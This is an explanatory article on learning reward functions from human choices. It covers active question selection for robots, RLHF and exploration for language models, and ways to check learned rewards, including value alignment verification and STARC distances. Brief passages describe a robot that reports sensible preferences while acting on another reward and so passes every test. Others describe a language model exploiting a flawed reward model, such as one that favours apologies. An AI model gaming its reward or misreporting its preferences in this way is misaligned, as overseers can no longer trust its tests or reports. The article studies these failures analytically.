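The drawback is that the program chooses the tenth question in a batch without using the answers to the first nine. In an artificial task where the program could choose the features directly, it learned more per question by choosing questions one at a time than with any batch method. This drawback is probably greatest at the start, when each answer changes the posterior most, so Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches.

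They also prove that two of their batch methods eventually remove nearly as much volume as the best adaptive strategy. For 95% of that volume and batches of ten, the bound allows 30 times as many questions, because it assumes nine in every ten are useless. A more serious weakness is that comparing identical trajectories also removes volume, so the bound doesn't ensure the program learns anything.

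Ten people tested successive elimination on the driving and tossing tasks, answering 150 questions for each. About 70 answers were enough for the simulated car to drive safely and sensibly, in the researchers' judgement, and about 100 were enough for tossing. Most people's driving preferences were similar, but one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

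Newer work tries to avoid relying on the fixed pool. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sample weight vectors that differ widely, plan the best trajectory for each, and ask about the most informative pair. Their program also searches for a setting in which the trajectories differ usefully, for example by changing a road from grass to gravel.

This means the program must again plan trajectories for every question. With ten weight vectors and 20 possible settings, it would have to plan 200 trajectories to choose one pair. That is still far less planning than solving an MDP at each step of a random walk, but Tung and colleagues name computation as a limitation.

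They tested CRED on 25 people, who answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot chose a route that avoided asphalt. One rival method used random trajectories in varied settings, and another used trajectories planned from the current average weights, with some random exploration. The table gives medians, and the first two rows show the correlation between learned and intended rewards:

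| | CRED | Random trajectories | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage over random trajectories was not statistically significant for the coffee task. Random trajectories had been competitive in simulation on the delivery task, but people found them harder to compare, partly because the trajectories didn't have to reach the destination. Six answers are very few, so this result is encouraging for robots with a handful of known features. But the participants were told what to prefer, and in the coffee task, two of the four features had nearly all the intended weight.

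Neural networks can replace the weighted sum, but they generally need more answers. *PAWS* (2026) collected 500 comparisons for each of two simulated robot tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, from ten people who each made 50 per task. On the door task, one version of the method significantly outperformed every rival, and another outperformed all but one.

Other researchers get more from each interaction by showing more than two trajectories. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a group interface with ordinary pairs in two-hour sessions with expert users. Policies trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. The experts rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but found pairs easier to use. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people ranked several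 ways for a robot to hand over an object. In a pilot study, participants needed to refer back to trajectories they had seen earlier, so the researchers added a place to keep a favourite.

Correlation with the true reward is an imperfect measure of success, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 participants, also measures the robot's regret, averaged over its remaining uncertainty about the reward. Both measures require a known true reward, which researchers can supply by telling people what to prefer or using the simulator's score.

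A simulator's score may not match what people want. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour and were shown each segment's true total reward to use as a tiebreaker. The paper reports that in some comparisons most of them chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A study of five people is weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, a robot that learned their preferences correctly would score worse in the simulator.

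## Learning a reward for language models

A language model's response is also a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every next token. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Robot researchers could pick a few features in advance, such as speed and distance from other cars, but nobody has a short list of features that determines whether an essay or a medical answer is good. The reward function is therefore usually a neural network with billions of parameters.

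### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one in each pair.
2. A program trains a reward model, which is a neural network that scores responses, to predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The program then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

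The last step normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the language model before this training. As Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, set out, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence. The best policy has an exact formula:

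$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model writes the better one 1% of the time. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, the best policy writes that response 2.7% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1, and over 99% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so a program can't compute it. Instead, the program has the model write some responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. It repeats this many times, without any proof that the result is close to the best policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward through the probabilities of the two models, so it can train the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

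The regret guarantees from earlier sections don't apply here because they rely on rewards that are linear in the unknown parameters, and a neural network's score isn't. The set of networks consistent with the answers therefore has no description that a solver could use, so researchers can't compute max regret. They often report a win rate instead, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The win rate measures improvement over the starting model but not the distance from the best policy.

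### Learning while the answers arrive

Collecting human choices is a major cost of RLHF. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares four ways to use them. The experiments started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and had 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, with one choice per prompt.

| Method | Which model writes the responses | When training happens |
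|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest model, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch on all choices so far, every 400 batches |
| Online | The current model | A small update after every batch |
| Information-directed | The current model, with the program picking the pair to compare | A small update after every batch |

In offline training, the language model gradually learns to write responses unlike those in the comparisons, but the reward model still has to score them. Periodic training reduces this problem by collecting choices about newer responses. But it trains both models from scratch once for every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so using 200,000 choices means training them about eight times. Online training updates the existing models instead.

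Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In these methods, the training signal for a response is $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that it beats another response. If the better response has a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 for it and −0.2 for the other. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to both signals. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse, and the model performed better than with a lower learning rate. They don't explain why the nudge works.

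### One hundred small networks

To choose an informative question, the program must estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Computing a posterior over billions of parameters is impractical, so Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 small networks. They share the large network that processes the prompt and response, and each adds its own correction to the main score.

Each correction has one part from a random network that never changes and another from a network that trains on the choices. The trained part learns to offset the random part on familiar kinds of response but not on unfamiliar ones, so the 100 scores differ on the unfamiliar ones. The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

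For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win, and the program asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Unlike volume removal, this rule gives identical options a score of zero, because every member predicts 0.5. For the three pairs of robot trajectories in the previous section's example, the variances would be 0, 0.20 and 0.15, which puts the pairs in the same order as information gain does.

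One test prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Choosing the pair needs little extra computation. The large network processes each of the 16 responses once, and the small networks then produce 1,600 scores. The plain online method also generates 16 responses per prompt but picks two at random. Both methods can only collect preferences on responses sampled from the current model.

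The same kind of ensemble can also determine whether to request a label at all. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a model to score each step of a solution, and sends a solution to a more expensive language model for labelling only when the ensemble is uncertain about it.

### Testing the tenfold gain

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method reached the same win rate as offline training with 200,000. The comparison somewhat favored the offline method, which kept the best of its saved versions. Asghari and colleagues also project that the information-directed method would need one million choices to match offline training with one billion.

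The choices in this experiment came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues argue that because it is much larger than the models they trained, its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. This is reasonable about complexity, but the simulator also draws its choices from a Bradley–Terry model, exactly as the learning methods assume. Real people disagree with one another and make mistakes that don't follow that model.

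The same simulator also judged the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. If it wrongly scores confident or long-winded answers higher, for example, a method that learns this bias faster will get a higher win rate. The experiment therefore supports a tenfold gain in learning the simulator's preferences, but how much of that gain would remain with human judges is uncertain.

The tenfold figure also combines two changes, online training and better choice of pairs. Online training alone did much better than offline training, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

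The thousandfold figure comes from fitting this curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and a larger $b$ means faster improvement. The gain between two such curves grows as a power of $n$. An increase from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If $b$ were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

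The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used, and that both methods would eventually win nearly every comparison. The thousandfold gain is better treated as a hypothesis. Even the tenfold gain would be difficult to check independently, because the report isn't intended to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

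### Label counts for a linear reward

Theoretical results on how many labels are enough cover only much simpler reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) assumes that a fixed network turns each pair of responses into a list of $d$ numbers, $z$. The difference in reward between the two responses is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot z$, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The program must learn which response is better in every pair in a fixed pool, where no pair is exactly tied.

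The number of labels depends on how hard the particular pool is. If the program spends a share $q_z$ of its labels on each pair $z$, the difficulty is

$$\rho^* = \min_q \max_z \frac{z^\top H(q)^{-1} z}{(\theta \cdot z)^2}$$

where $H(q)$ is the average information per label about the weights. The numerator is the variance of the estimated reward difference after one average label, and $n$ labels divide it by $n$. To find which response is better, the program must make the standard error smaller than the true difference, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\rho^*$. Zhao and Jun give an algorithm whose label count has a leading term proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors.

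They also prove that no method can do much better if reward differences are small. Any method needs at least about $8\kappa\rho^* \log(1/\delta)$ labels, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error and $\kappa$ is $p(1-p)$ for the most predictable choice in the pool. $8\kappa$ is about 1.6 if the largest reward difference is 1, but only 0.0004 if it is 10, which makes the lower bound very weak.

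Their simpler greedy rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of its estimated reward difference from half the width of its confidence interval. A pair with an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because the better response is already clear. A pair with an estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 scores 0.4, so the program selects that pair for comparison.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are $d$ pairs with unrelated rewards, and the reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is $\varepsilon$. A rule that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

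But most of the greedy rule's labels can go to pairs where a mistake hardly matters. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the rule uses on the order of 10,000 labels on one pair, even though choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.01. A program that minimised regret would stop much earlier. Zhao and Jun respond that a reward model should rank all responses accurately, not just identify the best one. They leave open how this accuracy affects the language model trained with the reward model.

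The constants in the guarantee are also huge. Their main algorithm begins with a warm-up phase. With 1,000 features, the formula for the length of that phase gives over a billion labels. In a synthetic test with 15 features and 100 pairs, the formula requires more than three million warm-up labels, but the version they ran used 75. The theory is more useful for suggesting which pairs to ask about than for predicting how many labels a project will need.

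### Good responses that the model rarely writes

Zhao and Jun's program starts with a fixed pool, but in online RLHF the language model has to write the responses first, and labelers can't choose the best response if the model never writes it. Xie and colleagues prove that sampling from the current model, which they call passive exploration, can require exponentially many labels when $\lambda$ is small.

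Suppose there are two possible responses and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The better response has a reward 0.25 higher than the other, but the reference model writes it only once in 268,000 attempts. Always writing it would have a penalty of $0.01 \times \log 268{,}000 = 0.125$, so the best policy improves on the reference model by at least 0.125. If each comparison samples two responses at the reference model's rates, there is a 37% chance that the better one won't appear in 134,000 comparisons.

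More generally, Xie and colleagues show that for every $\lambda$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO can stay at least 0.125 below the best result throughout

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\lambda)}$$

comparisons. Halving $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.005 increases this from 134,000 to 36 billion. This is a worst case, and a reference model that often writes good responses avoids it.

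A strong penalty also avoids the problem, because it keeps the best policy close to the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. When $\lambda$ is 1, this factor is about 2.7, so any response the best policy often produces is already fairly common. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses such a limit to prove that total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if the program just follows its current estimates. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for strong penalties and finds that deliberate exploration can give a better guarantee as the penalty weakens.

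These results are consistent with the exponential bound because a logarithmic bound can include a very large constant. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the factor is already 22,026. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows another benefit of the penalty. If the reference model covers good responses well, the number of labels needed to come within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best result grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error only doubles the labels needed.

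But the program needs fewer labels partly because its target policy requires less change. In the first example in this section, the best policy for $\lambda = 1$ still writes the better response only 2.7% of the time.

### What exploration bonuses change

An exploration bonus encourages the language model to write responses that nobody has compared yet. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the quantity that DPO minimises:

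$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model. Minimising the extra term makes them less likely and moves probability to other responses, which can then appear in later comparisons. If people dislike those other responses, the DPO loss reduces their probability again. Under certain conditions on how hard the problem is to explore, XPO finds a near-optimal policy without the exponential number of labels, even if the reference model rarely produces good responses.

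A bonus can also have no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) studies an earlier formulation whose bonus grows as the reward model raises the best achievable score. The reward model can raise it by adding the same amount to every response's score, which doesn't change any predicted choice, so the language model's policy stays the same. With some other penalties in place of the KL divergence, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already writes often. The versions that researchers ran, including XPO's, use approximations that avoid this failure, and Li and colleagues build a more general family of bonuses that includes these versions.

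*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger exploration bonus to pairs whose features differ from those already compared. A direction in feature space with 100 comparisons gets roughly a tenth of the bonus of a direction with one.

They present a regret bound that is supposed to improve when the comparisons cover all directions well. With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, the bound replaces the main exploration term $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum coverage in any direction. But they also assume that each feature vector has length at most 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The new term equals $d\sqrt{T}$ when $\gamma = 1/d$ and is larger when $\gamma$ is smaller. Under their assumptions, the new bound is therefore no better than the old one, apart from possible constants and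 logarithms. The proof also needs a linear reward.

In experiments, the gains from bonuses are much smaller than the exponential gap in theory would suggest. The table shows win rates against the starting model after three rounds of training:

| Test | DPO | XPO | Newer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Mistral model | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama model | 73.1% | 72.4% | 74.3–75.0% |
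| Zhang and colleagues, prompts similar to training | 72.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, general prompts | 91.2% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

Reward models supplied the preferences in all four tests, and Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model to score the results. The gains were probably small partly because these starting models already write acceptable responses to ordinary prompts.

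Li and colleagues tested this more directly with maths problems. They removed the problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts and trained on the other 12,000, using a program to check the answers. On three sets of test problems, the share solved within 16 attempts averaged 56.9% with DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with the new bonuses. This fits the theory that a bonus should help most when correct responses are rare.

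### Random pairs as a baseline

Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active selection with random pairs in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward.

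Active selection gave little or no improvement in win rate. With a small Qwen model and a strong open reward model as the judge, it made no significant difference, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge, it did worse. Each cycle of asking and updating also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

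Active selection did help when training one fragile model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges. Accuracy barely changed with active selection.

This negative result doesn't refute Asghari and colleagues, because the two selection rules are very different. When the difference in implied reward is large, the model already gives one response a high probability of winning, so the answer is often predictable. The ensemble rule selects pairs on which the ensemble's members disagree, and Zhao and Jun's rule selects pairs whose order is still uncertain. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover varied kinds of response, and reports better reward models than with other selection methods. These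 results suggest that active selection can save labels, but a poor rule can use a lot of computation and save none.

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Over 50 runs, the rewards learned with their rule predicted new human choices more accurately than those learned with random selection or four other rules. They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored their rule's picks higher on average than those from any other rule, although some confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

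Recorded choices are better evidence about people than a simulator's choices, but they limit a program to existing pairs. It can't get a label for a response that the language model has just written, or a second person's label for an existing pair. With live labellers, a program could also choose who labels each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind RLHF, describes methods that choose both the comparison and the labeller, because some people are more reliable or know more about the subject.

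## Checking the reward that was learned

Several experiments in the last section used reward models both to supply the preferences and to score the results, so a flaw in those models could have gone unnoticed. Anyone who plans to use a learned reward needs to know whether they can stop asking questions, whether the reward ranks outcomes as the person answering them does, and whether an agent that optimises it will behave acceptably.

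A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. In the random MDPs, Regan and Boutilier's program could stop with an optimal policy while most rewards were still uncertain, so it couldn't have ranked every outcome. In the holiday example, the worst possible policy had a max regret of zero. A reward model can also rank nearly all responses correctly while a language model learns to write the few that the reward model ranks wrongly.

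### Different rewards, same policy

Take again the choice between the city and the coast, with a discount factor of 0.9 and true rewards of 4 for a year in the city, 0 for moving and 6 for a year on the coast. The table compares these with three learned rewards, using the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of numbers:

| Rewards (city, move, coast) | Distance from the truth | Value of staying | Value of moving at once |
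|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 6 (true) | 0 | 40 | 54 |
| 40, 0, 60 | 64.9 | 400 | 540 |
| 4, 9, 5 | 9.1 | 40 | 54 |
| 6, 0, 5 | 2.2 | 60 | 45 |

The reward in the last row is numerically closest to the true reward, but it is the only one that leads to the wrong policy, which leaves the person 14 worse off.

The second row multiplies every reward by ten, which doesn't change any choice. The third row is an example of potential shaping, which gives each state a number $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is 0 in the city and 10 on the coast, so the shaping adds 9 to the reward for moving to the coast and subtracts 1 for each year spent there afterwards. The discounted total of those yearly losses is 9, which cancels the gain from moving. The bonus for packing in the holiday example was harmful because nothing cancelled it.

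*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by no more than positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.

Numerical closeness does limit the loss in absolute terms. If the learned reward is within $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of the true reward in every state, the resulting policy loses at most $\epsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the loss is at most 1 if every reward is accurate to within 0.05. But this bound depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide the true rewards by 1,000, reversing their signs changes no reward by more than 0.012 but reverses the order of all policies. The resulting policy then has the largest possible loss, even though that loss is small in these units.

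### A short test for any robot

Suppose a robot already has a reward function, and a person wants to know whether it is acceptable. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ $\epsilon$-value aligned if its regret under the person's reward $R$ is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting state:

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s$$

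The analysis begins with exact alignment, where $\epsilon$ is 0. It assumes that the person can write down their own reward, that the robot acts optimally for its reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, with weights $w$ for the person and $w'$ for the robot.

In the city example, the person's best policy is to move at once. The alternative to check is staying one more year and then moving. The features are the discounted numbers of city years, moves and coast years:

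| First action | City years | Moves | Coast years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move now | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Stay a year, then move | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Difference | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The robot passes if its own weights give this difference a positive value. The rewards in the first table give values of 1.4, 14, 1.4 and −1.5, so only a robot with the last reward fails. The shaped reward gives exactly the same value as the true one.

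A larger MDP has one such row for each state $s$, each action $a$ that is optimal there for the person, and each action $b$ that isn't. If $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the list of expected feature totals from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the person's best policy, the row is $\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}$. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $\Delta$, and the test is

$$\Delta w' > 0$$

Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that pass this test the "aligned reward polytope". The proof that passing is enough has two steps. First, if every row is positive, no single change of action improves the person's best policy under the robot's reward, so this policy is optimal for the robot too. Second, every action the person would reject is then strictly worse under the robot's reward, so the robot never takes one.

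The inequalities have to be strict. A robot whose rewards are all zero would satisfy $\Delta w' \ge 0$, but it is indifferent between all policies and might do anything. The test can fail an aligned robot if several actions are equally good for the person, because the robot may only use one of them and rank the others below a bad action.

The tester builds $\Delta$ by solving one MDP with the person's reward. The tester can then use the same matrix to check any number of robots without solving an MDP for each.

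### Removing redundant questions

Most rows in $\Delta$ are usually unnecessary. If a robot prefers green cells to white ones and white cells to blue ones, the program doesn't need to check that it prefers green to blue. To find such rows, the program sets one row aside and solves an LP for the lowest value that row could take while the others hold. If that value isn't negative, the other rows imply this one, and the program discards it. One pass through the matrix, with one LP per row, is enough.

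Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an island gridworld. The person's reward is 50 for reaching a green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. After the program removes redundant rows, two comparisons between trajectories can verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One tests whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and the other tests whether it prefers white cells to water. A robot with rewards of 5, −0.1 and −5 correctly passes, since these are the person's rewards divided by 10.

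The number of queries depends on what the robot can report. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The island figures assume that moves always succeed, so $d$ is 1.

| What the robot reports | Queries needed | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a given state | At most $k$ | 3 |
| Its long-term value for a given state or action | At most $k(d+1)$ | 6 |
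| Its preference between two trajectories | Grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, if the trajectories are random | 2, if chosen well |
| Its action in a given state | No finite number is enough | – |

The tester recovers the weights by solving $k$ linear equations when given rewards for single states. If given long-term values instead, the tester first calculates each reward by subtracting the discounted value of what follows.

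### Two queries for a whole family of MDPs

Passing the test for one MDP doesn't show that the robot would behave well in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can verify $\epsilon$-alignment in every MDP with the same states and human reward function, even if the actions and transition probabilities differ.

Rewards are first rescaled so that the person's worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The tester then builds two artificial MDPs in which the robot has two choices in every state except the best and worst. It can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and to the worst state otherwise. Decision analysts use the same kind of gamble to elicit utilities.

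Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the person. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the allowed error is 0.05. In one MDP, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.55, so the robot should stay. In the other, the probability is 0.65, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. Each MDP sets its probabilities this way for every state, so the two policies together check the whole reward function.

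Learning the robot's reward would take more queries than verifying it. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Amin and Singh that policy queries of this kind can determine an unknown reward to within $\epsilon$ using on the order of $\log|S| + \log(1/\epsilon)$ queries, where $|S|$ is the number of states. That method uses binary search, so once the best and worst states are known, it takes about four policies to narrow the value of every other state from the whole range to a width of 0.1. Verification always takes two policies, because the tester already has a value for each state and only has to check just below and just above it.

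However, each of these queries returns the robot's complete policy. With 1,000 states, the two policies contain 1,996 separate decisions. The tester must also know the person's reward for every state and be able to change what every action does, which may be possible for software in a simulator but not for a robot in someone's kitchen.

### Tests built from a person's choices

Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests for the driving simulator from comparisons chosen for their information gain. Their program removes duplicate questions, then uses the average of the posterior weights to estimate how much better one trajectory in each question is than the other. It drops questions where the difference is less than $\epsilon$, since an acceptable robot might answer those differently. It then uses linear programs to remove redundant questions.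 A robot passes if it answers all the remaining questions as the person did.

With simulated preferences, the best tests classified 100% of the candidate rewards correctly, including one test with only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons barely improved accuracy. But Brown and colleagues counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on all the sufficiently clear comparisons in a set of over 1,000. The result therefore shows that a candidate's answers to a few questions can predict its answers to many others, and doesn't directly measure how well a car would drive.

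A pilot with human labels gives only weak evidence that the method works with people. It reached 72% accuracy on a set of candidate rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers supplied the labels themselves. To decide whether a candidate was really aligned, they watched one trajectory that was optimal for it and judged whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because a reward that produces one sensible drive may still cause bad behaviour in situations the drive didn't reach.

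Accuracy also depends on $\epsilon$, and in the pilot it peaked when $\epsilon$ was about 1. Lower values kept questions that acceptable candidates got wrong, and higher values removed so many questions that bad candidates passed. Some elicited questions compare two poor trajectories, so a robot that would never choose either can fail the test by ranking them differently from the person.

### What the proofs depend on

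The exact tests assume that a robot's answers and actions come from the same reward function. A robot that reports sensible preferences but acts on a different reward function can pass every comparison and still behave badly.

Observing a robot's actions avoids relying on reports but can't prove that the robot is aligned. A robot that chooses a harmful action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of choosing acceptable actions in all 100 observations of that state. Any finite number of observations leaves some chance of missing the problem, and the robot may behave differently in states that nobody tested.

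Action queries can still catch many misaligned robots. In random gridworlds, asking each robot for its actions along a few informative trajectories detected nearly all the misaligned ones. Asking only in the states that matched the non-redundant rows of $\Delta$ took fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass. Neither method would fail an aligned robot.

The assumption of shared linear features is also strong. If a household robot's reward depends on noise but the tester's features don't include it, no row in $\Delta$ tests how the robot treats noise. Brown and colleagues respond that the features can be complex and can even come from a neural network whose last layer is linear. This makes the assumption less restrictive, but two separately trained networks will generally have different features, so the weights of one can't be checked against inequalities written for the other. For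 a language model, researchers also can't construct $\Delta$, because nobody can compute the person's optimal policy.

### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, they can measure how far a learned reward is from it while ignoring differences that don't change how policies are ranked. Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances do this. To compute one, researchers first replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions related by potential shaping. They then rescale both standard versions to the same size and measure the distance between them.

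One way to get the standard version is to fix any policy $\pi$ and compute

$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

which is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once than to follow $\pi$ throughout. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always staying put. With the true rewards in the city example, the values of the city and the coast are 40 and 60, so moving scores $0 - 40 + 54 = 14$ and staying in either place scores 0. With the shaped rewards of 4, 9 and 5, the values are 40 and 50, and moving scores $9 - 40 + 45 = 14$ again. With 6, 0 and 5, it scores −15. After rescaling, the first two rewards are identical and the third is their exact opposite.

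*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the distance in which 0 means two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so a distance of 0.4 is only a little better than chance.

STARC distances give an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. The upper bound means that optimising a learned reward can't do much harm if its distance from the true reward is small. The lower bound means that a large distance always reflects a risk of harm, rather than a harmless difference in how the two rewards are written. EPIC, an earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues, ignores the transition probabilities, and Skalse and colleagues show that it provides neither bound for regret as they define it.

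Calculating these distances requires the true reward, so they can't certify a reward learned from a real person. They are more useful for comparing learning methods in simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simpler measure for this purpose, the agreement between the learned and true rewards' rankings of a set of trajectories. They did not train policies because that required too much computation in their environments. They also see an advantage in checking the ranking of all trajectories instead of only the best ones. But an optimiser looks for the trajectories with the highest learned reward, so errors in ranking those can matter more than errors elsewhere.

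### Over-optimisation

When the choices come from real people, researchers usually check a neural reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of human choices outside the training data that it predicts correctly. This check doesn't require a true reward function, but it only measures accuracy on responses like those in the test set, and optimisation changes which responses the language model writes.

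An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a fairly accurate reward model can fail. The language model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Perhaps the bad response contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly favours. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. If we draw pairs of different responses at the starting probabilities, the reward model ranks 92% of them correctly, because the bad response is rare. The next table shows the best policy for weaker and weaker penalties $\lambda$ on moving away from the starting model:

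| Penalty | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
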